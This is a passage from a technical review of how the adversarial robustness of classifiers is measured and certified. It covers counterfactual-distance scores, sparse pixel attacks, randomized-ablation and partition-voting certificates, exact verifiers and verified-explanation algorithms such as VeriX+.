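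The scores are hard to compare because their scale starts at 1 instead of 0. SSIM cannot exceed 1, so $1/\text{SSIM}$ cannot fall below 1, and a network fooled on every image by an invisible change would score almost exactly 1. Only the excess over 1 is informative, and it is 0.17 for Inception-v3, 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.08 for MobileNet. Inception-v3's excess is nearly three times ResNet-50's, although its raw score is only about a tenth higher.

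The interval for Inception-v3 is also suspicious. Sharma and colleagues assume that the distances follow a normal distribution. If they applied the usual formula to 5,000 distances, an interval of ±0.08 implies a standard deviation of about 2.9. A normal distribution with that spread and a mean of 1.17 would put nearly half the distances below 1, which is impossible. It seems more likely that most distances are barely above 1 and a few are enormous. Just four images with an SSIM of 0.01, and so a distance of 100, would account for nearly all of that spread and add about 0.08 to the mean, which is almost all of Inception-v3's lead over MobileNet. A huge distance could mean that the network is very robust at that image or that the search went badly there, and either would raise the mean in the same way.

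CLEVER is not a settled standard for comparison either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* tested the same three architectures on 100 ImageNet images with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, a strong optimisation-based method. With the second most likely class as the target, the average L2 distances were 0.287 for Inception-v3, 0.212 for ResNet-50 and 0.190 for MobileNet. By this measure ResNet-50 was more robust than MobileNet, whereas CLEVER ranked it as less robust. The most robust network also depended on the target class. With the least likely class as the target, Inception-v3 had the smallest average distance, at 0.628, compared with 0.767 for ResNet-50 and 0.837 for MobileNet.

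### The test on tables

Sharma and colleagues also compared a decision tree, a support vector machine (SVM) and a small neural network on three standard data sets. The table gives the normalised score, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Data set | Decision tree | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.074 (73.25%) | 0.387 (81.42%) | 0.486 (98.61%) |
| Breast cancer | 0.081 (95.80%) | 0.121 (96.50%) | 0.124 (96.50%) |
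| Iris flowers | 0.132 (95.67%) | 0.235 (95.67%) | 0.241 (95.67%) |

The diabetes result is hard to interpret because the models also differ greatly in accuracy, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that the inaccurate tree leaves many points near its decision boundary. The Iris result is more informative because all three models are equally accurate, yet the tree's score is little more than half the others'. A plot of two of the features shows that the tree's boundaries run closer to the data points on average, so the distance reflects a difference that accuracy does not. The gaps between the SVM and the neural network on the last two data sets are tiny, and the scores are reported without uncertainty intervals.

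### What the search and the average conceal

The genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, so each distance it returns is an upper bound on the radius under the chosen distance measure, and the CERScore is an upper bound on the true mean. A better search would lower the score without any change to the model. The gap could be large for photographs, since an ImageNet image may have 150,528 input values and CERTIFAI caps the population at 30,000 candidates. Sharma and colleagues do not compare their distances with those of a strong attack on the same images, so the size of the gap is unknown. Comparisons between models would still be valid if the search overestimated all their distances in the same proportion, but the LeNet experiments show that a search can overestimate distances more for one network than for another. An advantage of the genetic algorithm over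 CLEVER and gradient-based attacks is that it does not use gradients, so Goodfellow's staircase would not mislead it.

Even with exact distances, the mean would hide the most fragile inputs. Suppose one model has a radius of 0.5 at every input, and another has a radius of 0.05 at half of the inputs and 1.2 at the rest. The second model has the higher mean, 0.625, but a change of 0.1 can overturn half of its predictions and none of the first model's. Adversarial frequency at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would show this difference. The difference matters for safety because an attacker may be able to choose the input.

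### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

Using counterfactuals to measure robustness assumes that they are adversarial examples, as Sharma and colleagues state outright. Wachter and colleagues had already noted the similarity. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent and ask why one seems to explain a decision and the other does not. They attribute the difference to semantics. For instance, a change in income means something to a loan applicant, but a change in scattered pixels does not.

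Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method return the same point. Suppose that the model's score is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and that the decision changes where the score is zero. The shortest L2 change that reaches this boundary is

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

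This is precisely the step that the attack DeepFool takes. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues and the CW attack give the same change under suitable settings. If $w = (3,4)$ and $f(x) = -5$, all three add 0.6 to the first feature and 0.8 to the second, a change of length 1. Wachter's method minimises the squared error in the score plus $\lambda$ times the distance, and its solution reaches the boundary only as $\lambda$ approaches zero. (Pawelczyk and colleagues name a positive value of $\lambda$ instead, which does not follow from their own formula for the solution.)

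Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare a counterfactual method with an attack, both of which use a generative model to look for realistic inputs. The two solve the same problem if they share the generative model and the counterfactual method lets every feature change, even ones such as age. In one of CERTIFAI's diabetes examples, the unrestricted search gave a person the infeasible advice to lower their body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1. With limits on the feature values, the advice was to lower their glucose from 115 to 71. Such limits make the advice usable, but they can also raise the robustness score, because they remove candidate counterfactuals that an attacker could still use by falsifying a form. The distance to the nearest remaining counterfactual can only stay the same or grow.

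Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, agrees that the same optimisation problem can produce both, but argues that they differ in two respects. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, whereas an adversarial example can be somewhat farther away and still fool the model. Suppose a rejected loan applicant would get the loan if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. That is a counterfactual, and she might then deserve the loan. If she would instead get it by claiming two more pets than she has, that is an adversarial example, because nothing relevant to the loan has changed.

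Freiesleben's first distinction creates a problem for any score that treats a larger distance as better. When the nearest counterfactual really belongs to the other class, the model is right to change its prediction, and changing it only farther away would be a mistake. A model that gives every input the same answer has no counterfactuals, so its robust radius is infinite, but it is useless. The distance is easiest to interpret as a measure of robustness when it is too short for the true class to have changed.

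### Robust training and the cost of counterfactuals

If the distance tracks robustness, then training a model to resist attacks should push its counterfactuals farther away. *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (2023) tested this for recourse, the changes that would get a person the decision they want. On three real-world data sets and two types of model, adversarially robust models significantly raised the cost of recourse (the size of the changes) and lowered its validity (the share of suggested changes that actually produce the new decision). The higher cost supports the idea behind the CERScore, but it also shows that robustness that serves the model's owner can burden a rejected applicant. Because validity is lower, a score that averaged only successful searches would leave out more of the hard cases for robust models than for ordinary ones.

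The relationship between robustness and counterfactual distance may depend on the training method. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) cites earlier work that associated larger perturbation bounds in training with higher recourse costs. It then tests adaptive training, which varies the bound across training examples, and reports a better trade-off between robustness and cost than with ordinary adversarial training. If a model can become more robust without raising recourse costs, as the title claims, then the average cost would not reflect that improvement. This could happen when the cost adds up changes across features, because an L∞ radius limits only the largest change to any one feature and the two need not rise together.

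### Newer black-box methods

Recent work on counterfactual search considers more than distance. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, treat the number of changed features and the size of the changes as separate properties. Their algorithm optimises four objectives in order of priority, starting with validity, and uses each later objective only to separate candidates that are nearly tied on the previous one. This may produce better advice, but the algorithm can choose a candidate that is farther from the original than another, so averaging these distances would not estimate the robust radius even if the search were perfect.

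Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add random Gaussian noise to the numeric features of the test inputs instead of searching for a counterfactual. They measure the model's mean squared error, or a similar error for classifiers, and repeat the process many times. Their score is the smallest error level that the model stays within in at least 95% of cases, so a lower score is better. They then increase the noise and plot the score as a multiple of the error without noise. They also calculate an index from 0 to 1 that compares the shapes of these curves between data sets, with a higher value meaning greater robustness. The table gives their results when noise, measured in units of each feature's standard deviation, is added to every numeric feature.

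| Data set | Noise at which the score reaches twice the original error | Overall robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.055 | 0.987 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.663 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.153 | 0.171 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0.404 |
| Heart disease | not reached at 1 | 0.276 |

The two measures contradict each other. The cancer-deaths model has the best index, but as noise increases it is the first to reach twice its original error. The index rescales every curve to between 0 and 1, so it measures how early a model's error approaches its own ceiling. For cancer deaths, the fitted ceiling is about 242 times the original error. The noise level at which the error doubles is easier to interpret, although comparing it between regression and classification tasks is still questionable.

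Testing with random noise avoids the inflation that a weak search causes, because it requires no search, and more samples make the estimate more precise. But it measures robustness to typical disturbances, and an adversarial example can be very atypical. For example, suppose a linear score adds up 784 pixels with equal weight. Independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each pixel shifts the total by only about $\sqrt{784}\,\sigma = 28\sigma$, because most of it cancels out. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\sigma$ in the same direction shifts the total by $784\sigma$, which is 28 times as much.

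## How many features must change before the prediction does, and can that be certified?

The L0 distance to a counterfactual counts only how many features change, whereas most other distances also depend on how much each one changes. The robust radius in L0 is therefore the size of an explanation, namely the smallest contrastive set.

### Counting changed features

Izza and Marques-Silva state this link slightly too strongly, in a proposition that a set $Y$ is contrastive exactly when an adversarial example exists at L0 distance $|Y|$. In the dolphin example, changing the gills alone flips the answer, so an adversarial example exists at distance 1. The beak alone is also a set of size 1, but it is not contrastive. The equivalence does hold for the minimum sizes, which are enough for a robustness measure.

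An attack needs to find only one contrastive set, whereas a certificate for $r$ features must rule out every contrastive set of that size. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of them, and each chosen pixel can take many values.

Two details of counting matter when comparing results. L0 distances are whole numbers, so a certificate for $r$ features shows that the radius is at least $r + 1$. The certificates below also count a pixel in a colour image as one feature, while some attacks count each of its three values separately.

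### Attacks that change a few pixels

Sparse attacks try to change as few features as possible. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *FocusBranch* that because the number of changed features has no useful gradient, these attacks usually either rely on local search or replace the count with a smooth approximation and use gradient descent.

In some small networks, changing a single pixel can overturn only a minority of correct predictions. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) lists results from an exact verifier that checked the first 100 test images for each network. A network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 70 of the images correctly, and changing one pixel could overturn nine of those predictions (13%). For two networks that recognise items of clothing, the figures were 8 of 83 and 3 of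 86. For five MNIST networks, they ranged from one to five out of nearly 100.

Most images need a few more pixels changed. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) cites an average of 8.5 pixels on MNIST and 5.9 on CIFAR-10 for the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. For the Pointwise attack, which needs only the model's outputs, it cites a median of 9 pixels on an unprotected MNIST network and 4 on one trained to resist small L∞ changes. These figures are upper bounds on the minimum number of pixels, so they cannot prove that the second network needs fewer, but they suggest that training against small changes to every pixel can leave a network more exposed to large changes to a few.

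Deng and colleagues used σ-zero, a recent gradient-based attack, as their main source of known adversarial examples. For one MNIST network with 1,000 neurons, which classified 99 of 100 images correctly, they had adversarial examples that changed at most three pixels for 8 images, at most four for 17, at most five for 31 and at most six for 40. For the other 59 correctly classified images, the attacks don't show whether changing six pixels is enough to change the prediction.

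### Certificates from random ablation

Levine and Feizi certify a number of pixels that can change without changing the prediction. They classify many copies of the image, each keeping only $k$ of its $d$ pixels, and take a vote.

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random, keep their values, and mark all the others as missing. (The input format stores a grey value $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$ and a missing pixel as $(0,0)$, so a missing pixel differs from a black one.)
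2. Classify the incomplete image with a base classifier $f$, a network trained on such images.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 random choices of pixels and note which class gets the most votes.
4. Draw 10,000 new samples and use them to calculate a lower bound $p$, with 95% confidence, on the probability that $f$ returns this class.
5. Certify $r$ pixels if $p - \Delta > 0.5$, where $\Delta$ is the probability that a sample contains at least one of $r$ changed pixels.

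The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ would choose most often over all possible selections of $k$ pixels.

To find $\Delta$, count the selections. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to keep $k$ pixels, and $\binom{d-r}{k}$ of them avoid all the changed ones, so

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

If a selection avoids the changed pixels, the original and altered images produce the same incomplete copy, so $f$ gives both the same class. Only the other selections, a share $\Delta$ of the total, can change their votes, so an attacker can lower the leading class's share by at most $\Delta$. If that class would still have more than half of the votes after losing $\Delta$, the attacker cannot change the prediction.

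For an MNIST image with $d = 784$, $k = 45$ and $r = 8$, a selection misses any one changed pixel with probability about 0.943 and misses all eight with probability about 0.62. So $\Delta$ is about 0.38, and the leading class needs more than about 0.88 of the votes. For nine changed pixels, it needs more than about 0.91 of them. For twelve, $\Delta$ is about 0.51, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. With $k = 45$, therefore, no image can be certified for more than 11 changed pixels, however robust the classifier is.

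Keeping fewer pixels raises this ceiling but makes the images harder to recognise. The table gives Levine and Feizi's MNIST results for four values of $k$, with the ceiling calculated from the formula. The median includes misclassified images, which count as having no certificate.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified pixels | Most that a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
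| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate was 7 pixels, with an accuracy of 78%, compared with 93% for the same type of network without ablation. On 400 photographs from ImageNet, it was 16 pixels, with an accuracy of 61%, compared with 76% without ablation. The ImageNet median was low partly because the classifier got many images wrong. Among the images it classified correctly, the median was 33 pixels, one below the maximum of 34 for that value of $k$. The votes were almost unanimous for at least half of these images, so the choice of $k$ limited the certificate more than disagreement among the samples did.

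Marking pixels as missing is important to the method. Levine and Feizi compare their method with a concurrent one by Lee and colleagues that replaces pixels with random values, so the base classifier must infer which pixels are genuine. That method's median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, where it also counted each colour value as a separate feature. The marker can be as simple as the average grey, which reduced the MNIST median only from 8 to 7, presumably because few real pixels have exactly that value.

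### Certificates from separate groups of features

Voting can also produce a certificate without random sampling. In feature partition aggregation, the method of *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the features are split into fixed groups that do not overlap, and a separate submodel learns from each group. The submodels then vote. A changed feature can affect only the submodel that uses it, so at worst it moves one vote from the leading class to the runner-up. If the leading class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, a change to $r$ features cannot alter the result as long as

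$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r.$$

For example, if 25 submodels vote 17 to 8, changing four features leaves a majority of at least 13 to 12, but a fifth change could reverse the outcome. Each submodel trains only on its own group of features, so the guarantee still holds if an attacker alters those four features in the training data as well as in the input. Random ablation does not offer this protection.

This generalises the bound from disjoint sufficient sets, which requires every group to guarantee the prediction by itself. Here each group only has to guarantee one vote. For the majority rule with 101 features, disjoint sufficient sets certified no changes. If each feature forms its own group, the vote is 101 to 0 and the certificate covers 50 changes, which is the best possible.

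To certify eight pixels, feature partition aggregation needs at least 17 groups, even if the vote is unanimous, so each submodel sees only about 46 of the 784 pixels. Random ablation with $k = 45$ keeps almost the same number in each sample, but a unanimous vote certifies 11. Ablation certifies more because several changed pixels often fall into the same random sample and so affect only one vote, whereas an attacker who knows the fixed partition can place each change in a different group. However, feature partition aggregation evaluates each submodel only once, and its certificate is certain rather than statistical.

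### Exact verifiers for existing networks

An exact verifier for few-pixel changes analyzes the network without modifying it. Given enough time, it always determines whether changing $t$ pixels can alter the prediction.

Fast verifiers usually work with boxes, in which each pixel has its own permitted range. When an attacker may change any $t$ pixels, every pixel might be one of them, so the smallest box that contains all the altered images is the whole input space. No useful classifier gives the same prediction across that space. Checking each set of $t$ pixels separately avoids this problem but takes too long once $t$ exceeds two.

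*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoVerD, a verifier that checks sets of more than $t$ pixels, chosen so that every group of $t$ pixels lies inside at least one set. Suppose that an image has four pixels, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and two may change. The sets $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{a,b,d\}$ and $\{a,c,d\}$ contain all six pairs. If, for each set, the prediction stays the same however its three pixels vary, then three proofs cover all six pairs. When a proof fails, CoVerD splits that set into smaller ones and checks those. If the proof still fails for a set of only $t$ pixels, CoVerD passes that set to an exact solver.

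Each successful proof in this procedure also yields an explanation, because the pixels that stay fixed form a sufficient set. CoVerD certifies robustness by collecting sufficient sets until every choice of $t$ pixels lies outside at least one of them. A collection of $t + 1$ disjoint sufficient sets is a special case, since $t$ changed pixels cannot touch all of them. The verifier frees at most 200 pixels at a time, so each sufficient set contains at least 584 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels. The collection can therefore certify an image even if none of its sets would make a readable explanation.

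Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen speed this up with a more precise bound. Verifiers often bound a neuron's value from below with a linear function of the input. When every pixel may vary within its range (a box), the minimum of that function subtracts the largest decrease each pixel can cause. When only $t$ pixels may change, the minimum subtracts only the $t$ largest of these decreases. In their small example, a neuron's value starts at 3.95, and three inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The minimum over the box is −12, but if only two inputs may change, it is −10.6. Carrying this higher minimum through the rest of the network raises the lower bound on the output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output stays positive.

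This bound is usually too weak to certify a whole image by itself. When any one pixel could change, it proved robustness in 36 of the 95 robust cases for one MNIST network and in none of the 61 for the CIFAR-10 network. CoVerD applies the bound to only part of the image at a time, which made verification between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on the hardest robust cases.

FocusBranch, from Deng and colleagues, adds another way to divide the problem. To check five changes, it can begin with 784 cases, one for each pixel, in which that pixel and up to four others change. Proving a case safe eliminates every combination that includes its pixel. If 30 cases remain unproved, the verifier next checks only the 435 pairs of those 30 pixels instead of all 306,936 pairs in the image. It samples cases in advance to estimate whether this division or a covering like CoVerD's will be faster.

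Deng and colleagues tested eleven networks on 740 cases with no known adversarial example within five pixels. With 30 minutes per case, FocusBranch proved 641 robust, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the improved bound and 100 for the original CoVerD. Some of this gain comes from better use of the hardware. In a test without parallel processing, mostly at five and six pixels, the lead over the improved CoVerD shrank to 432 against 352. On convolutional networks, the type most common for images, FocusBranch proved fewer cases in that test than the improved CoVerD (140 against 155). Five of the benchmark's networks were trained to resist few-pixel changes, which makes them easier to verify.

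A certificate's validity also depends on the program that produces it. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a library for computing such bounds, reported some predictions as verified despite known adversarial examples within the stated limit. The method is sound, but the code assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, and some of their networks take inputs on a different scale.

### How far apart the bounds are

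An attack and an exact verifier together can determine much of the distribution of the radius on a small network. For the 1,000-neuron MNIST network and its 99 correctly classified images, the results were:

| Pixels that may change | Adversarial example known | Proved robust | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 91 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 81 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 47 | 21 |
| 6 | 40 | 13 | 46 |

At three pixels, the attacks missed nothing. At six, almost half of the images are unresolved. The attacks may have missed changes that alter the prediction, or the verifier may have failed to prove that no such changes exist. The median radius is at least 5, since 81 of the 99 predictions withstand any four changes, but the table gives no upper limit for it. The share of unresolved images varies by network. For one convolutional MNIST network, the verifier settled all 94 correctly classified images at five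 pixels, finding 67 robust and 27 not.

The gap is much wider for random ablation. On MNIST, the smoothed classifier has a certified median of 8 pixels, while the Pointwise attack needed a median of 31 pixels to change its prediction. Taken at face value, these medians place the typical radius anywhere from 9 to 31 pixels. Levine and Feizi compare the certified median with the 9 pixels that the same attack needed on an unprotected network and take this as a sign that the certificate is tight, but those two figures belong to different classifiers.

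Even that range is approximate. The certified median comes from the whole test set, while the attack median comes from 275 images and counts an attack as successful even if it only made the classifier abstain. A stronger attack might need far fewer than 31 pixels. The certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that every sample containing a changed pixel can become a vote against the leading class. With $k = 45$, the method can certify a radius of at most 11, so it could not show a true radius of 31.

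Exact verification closes the gap only on a small scale. Deng and colleagues tested networks with at most about 35,000 neurons, and they tested the largest on only ten images, with three pixels changed. The CIFAR-10 network classified nine of ten images correctly. With three pixels changed, four of those nine had known adversarial examples, FocusBranch proved four robust, and one remained unresolved. In language models, where a feature is a word, most certificates still rely on voting or ablation because direct verification is too difficult.

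### Which classifier the certificate covers

An ablation certificate for the smoothed classifier $g$ does not carry over to the base classifier $f$, whose votes $g$ counts. Suppose that $f$ classifies incomplete images well but bases its prediction for a complete image only on the top-left pixel. Because $g$ only runs $f$ on incomplete images, this defect affects neither the votes nor the certificates. But changing that one pixel is enough to change $f$'s prediction on the original image. The smallest contrastive set could therefore have more than eight pixels for $g$, while it has only one for $f$.

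Feature partition aggregation likewise certifies only the result of the vote; a single submodel's prediction may change when one of its own features changes. The certificate doesn't extend to a conventional network trained on all the features together, even one that gives the same predictions on every test image.

One therefore has to deploy the voting classifier to benefit from its certificate. For random ablation in Levine and Feizi's experiments, this means running the base network 10,000 times per prediction and accepting the lower accuracy reported above and occasional abstentions. The certificate also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong for each image because it is based on a sample of votes, though a larger sample can reduce this chance.

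## How are verified explanations computed, and how far does their size depend on the method?

A verifier that can certify that a prediction withstands a given change can also check whether a set of features is sufficient, provided it lets the user hold chosen features fixed. A simple loop that repeats this check produces a verified explanation. The loop returns one of possibly very many subset-minimal sets, so the number of features in the explanation depends on the search procedure as well as on the network.

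### The deletion algorithm

Huang and Marques-Silva compute an explanation within a bound ε by trying to delete features from it one at a time:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its present value. This set is sufficient because nothing can change.
2. Free the next feature in the traversal order, the order in which the algorithm tests features for removal.
3. Ask the verifier for an adversarial example within ε that changes only free features.
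4. If one exists, fix the feature again. If the verifier proves that none exists, leave the feature free.
5. After testing every feature once, return the fixed ones.

An input with $m$ features takes $m$ calls to the verifier. The fixed set stays sufficient throughout, and a single pass makes it subset-minimal. The algorithm fixes a feature again only when freeing it, along with the features already free, allows an adversarial example. That example still exists after more features are freed, so the feature would fail the test again.

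For the five-feature classifier from the first section, the order in which the algorithm tests the features changes the size of the explanation, even when the input is the same and the verifier makes no mistakes. The classifier's weights are 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and it outputs yes when the features present weigh at least 4. If the algorithm tests the features from first to last, it frees feature 1, because the others weigh 5. It then has to keep feature 2, frees feature 3, and has to keep features 4 and 5, which gives {2,4,5}. In the reverse order, it frees features 5, 4 and 3 and returns {1,2}.

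### Errors and timeouts

If a verifier reports that no adversarial example exists when one does, the algorithm frees a feature it should have kept, and the explanation is not sufficient. If the verifier fails to prove robustness that actually holds, the algorithm keeps a feature it could have freed, so the explanation is larger than necessary but still sufficient.

The usual names for these properties, "sound" and "complete", are confusing because authors apply them to different tasks. *VeriX* (2022) calls a checker sound if it confirms robustness only where robustness holds, and complete if it confirms every case where robustness holds. Huang and Marques-Silva apply the same words to the search for adversarial examples. They call a tool complete if it never misses an adversarial example, which is close to what *VeriX* calls sound.

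When the verifier runs out of time, Huang and Marques-Silva treat the feature as if the verifier had found an adversarial example, and fix it again. They prove that the final set is still sufficient, though some of its features may be unnecessary. If the verifier never finishes in time, the algorithm returns all the features, even for a prediction that no permitted change can overturn.

### The collision-avoidance test

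Huang and Marques-Silva tested the algorithm on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five input features, five possible outputs and 300 ReLU units. They drew three random inputs per network and computed explanations at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 with the verifier Marabou, allowing up to 80 minutes per query. Earlier formal methods, which put no bound on the changes, had worked only on networks with up to about 20 ReLU units.

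The larger bound took more time because the verifier had a larger region to search. The paper plots run times but not explanation sizes, which could only range from zero to five features. The test therefore covers only whether the computation is feasible, and only for inputs that need five queries each, whereas an image needs hundreds.

### VeriX and VeriX+

VeriX applies the deletion algorithm to images. To choose the traversal order, it sets each pixel to zero or inverts its brightness and measures how much the network's confidence changes. It then tests the least influential pixels first, so as to free as many unimportant pixels as possible before reaching the important ones. However, the measurement does not depend on ε. Inverting a black pixel makes it white, even if the explanation only has to allow for a change of 5%.

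*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which makes four changes to the method. The first changes the order, the second and fourth save time, and the third affects time and explanation size.

**Bound propagation.** VeriX+ lets one pixel vary by up to ε, holds the rest fixed, and passes the resulting range of values through the network layer by layer to get a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It repeats this for every pixel and tests the pixels with the highest bounds first, since changing them can lower the score the least.

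VeriX+ uses binary search to try to free half of the pixels at once. If that fails, it divides the half again. The pixel order and the resulting explanation stay the same. Two calls are enough if every pixel can be freed. If none can, the worst-case formula from Wu and colleagues gives 1,295 calls for a 784-pixel image, compared with 784 for testing one pixel at a time. Bassan and Katz had earlier proposed a series of binary searches, each of which finds the next feature that the explanation must keep.

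**QuickXplain**, an older algorithm, also divides the features in two, but if it can't free the first half, it tries to free the second. If it can't free either half as a whole, it works through the first half with the second fixed, then through the second half with only the features it couldn't free from the first half fixed. It can therefore depart from the given order and find a different explanation, usually a slightly smaller one.

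**Confidence ranking.** With ten classes, checking one set can take nine queries, one for each class that might replace the prediction. VeriX+ starts with the class the network ranks second, because a failure is most likely there and one failure ends the check.

The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation. Wu and colleagues computed explanations for the first 100 test images of each data set, leaving out images that were already ε-robust. The bound ε was 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other data sets. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs, FC stands for a fully connected network, and CNN stands for a convolutional one.

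| Network | VeriX order | VeriX order with QuickXplain | Bound-propagation order | Bound-propagation order with QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 186.7 | 186.3 | 179.5 | 179.0 |
| MNIST-CNN | 105.7 | 105.7 | 100.8 | 100.6 |
| GTSRB-FC | 529.4 | 485.0 | 333.6 | 333.4 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 569.0 | 506.0 | 355.8 | 355.3 |
| CIFAR10-FC | 588.9 | 582.4 | 465.8 | 465.7 |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 664.8 | 652.9 | 553.5 | 552.8 |

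On both GTSRB networks, the new order makes explanations about 37% smaller, with no change to the network, the images or ε. On MNIST, the reduction is only 4% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the original MNIST explanations were already close to the minimum size, but they did not compute it. QuickXplain helps noticeably when the order is poor but hardly at all when it is good.

The savings in time were larger. For GTSRB-CNN, the average time fell from 1,898 seconds with VeriX to 251 with the new order, binary search and confidence ranking. The version published in 2026, *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, also applies the method to transformers, including ones for aircraft taxiing and sentiment analysis.

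### A change of order can change the comparison

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that a prediction depends on the margin between the predicted class's score and the next-highest score, not on the predicted class's score alone. They therefore rank pixels by a lower bound on this margin, calculated with either simple intervals or α-CROWN, an analysis that takes more computation. They compared these orders with the two earlier ones on fully connected networks with 20 or 100 ReLU units, using the same verifier throughout. The table gives the average explanation size over 100 images.

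| Data and network | ε | VeriX order | VeriX+ order | Margin order (α-CROWN) | Margin order (intervals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20 units | 0.1 | 91.3 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 70.9 |
| MNIST, 100 units | 0.2 | 94.0 | 77.5 | 102.4 | 82.7 |
| GTSRB, 20 units | 0.05 | 737.0 | 357.3 | 352.3 | 355.5 |
| GTSRB, 100 units | 0.1 | 851.6 | 289.6 | 287.0 | 287.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 units | 2/255 | 310.6 | 222.7 | 204.2 | 221.0 |

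No order gives the smallest explanations in every case. The α-CROWN order gives the smallest on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 but the largest on the bigger MNIST network.

The GTSRB rows also show that a comparison between two networks can depend on the order chosen, even when both networks use the same one. With three of the orders, the larger network has smaller explanations than the smaller one, although its pixels may change by twice as much. De Palma and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger network is more robust, which is reasonable because a larger ε can never reduce the minimum explanation size. With the VeriX order, however, the larger network has larger explanations, so the results for that order are not evidence that it is more robust.

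Size also depends on which classes an explanation has to rule out. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, guarantee only that the prediction won't change to one class chosen by the user. An explanation that rules out every other class also rules out the chosen one, so the minimum size for one class is never larger than the minimum for all of them, and may be much smaller.

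### Minimal and minimum explanations

All these algorithms are designed to find subset-minimal explanations, from which no feature can be removed, but such explanations can be far larger than the smallest one. Suppose a classifier with 784 yes/no features outputs yes if feature 1 is present or if all the others are, and that every feature is present. Feature 1 alone is a sufficient set. But if the deletion algorithm tests feature 1 first, it frees it and then has to keep the other 783, which also form a subset-minimal explanation.

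The longer explanation is useless to a reader, but it gives a tighter bound on the L0 radius. By the inequality $d \le m - |X| + 1$ from the second section, an explanation of 783 features limits the radius to at most 2, which is its true value, while the one-feature explanation allows any radius up to 784. Minimising the size therefore makes explanations easier to read, but not necessarily better evidence about the radius.

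Minimum explanations are rare in practice because finding them is harder than verification. De Palma and colleagues note that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that all known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For yes/no features, the search for an adversarial example is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because anyone given an example can check it by running the network once.

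Deciding whether changing at most $k$ features can flip the prediction is also in NP, because one can check a proposed change by running the network. A binary search over $k$ then finds the L0 radius, the smallest number of features that must change to flip the prediction. For 784 features, this search takes at most ten such decisions.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is an additional difficulty because it requires deciding whether some set of at most $k$ features keeps the prediction the same for all values of the other features. Checking a proposed set therefore takes a verifier rather than a single run of the network. Questions of this form belong to the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which most complexity theorists believe is strictly larger than NP.

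The difference remains even when verification is easy. For example, a classifier might sort its features into groups, which may overlap, and output yes if at least one feature in every group is present. When all the features are present, we can check whether a set is sufficient by removing all the other features and running the classifier once. The smallest change that flips the output is to remove every feature in the smallest group. But the smallest sufficient set is a minimum hitting set of the groups, which is NP-hard to find. The deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal set with only one quick test per feature.

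Neural additive models are an exception. Such a model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the outputs. Suppose that there are two classes and that each feature may change by up to ε independently. Let $c_j$ be the most that feature $j$ can lower the total, and let $g$ be the most that the total can fall without changing the prediction. It is safe to free a set $A$ exactly when

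$$\sum_{j \in A} c_j \le g.$$

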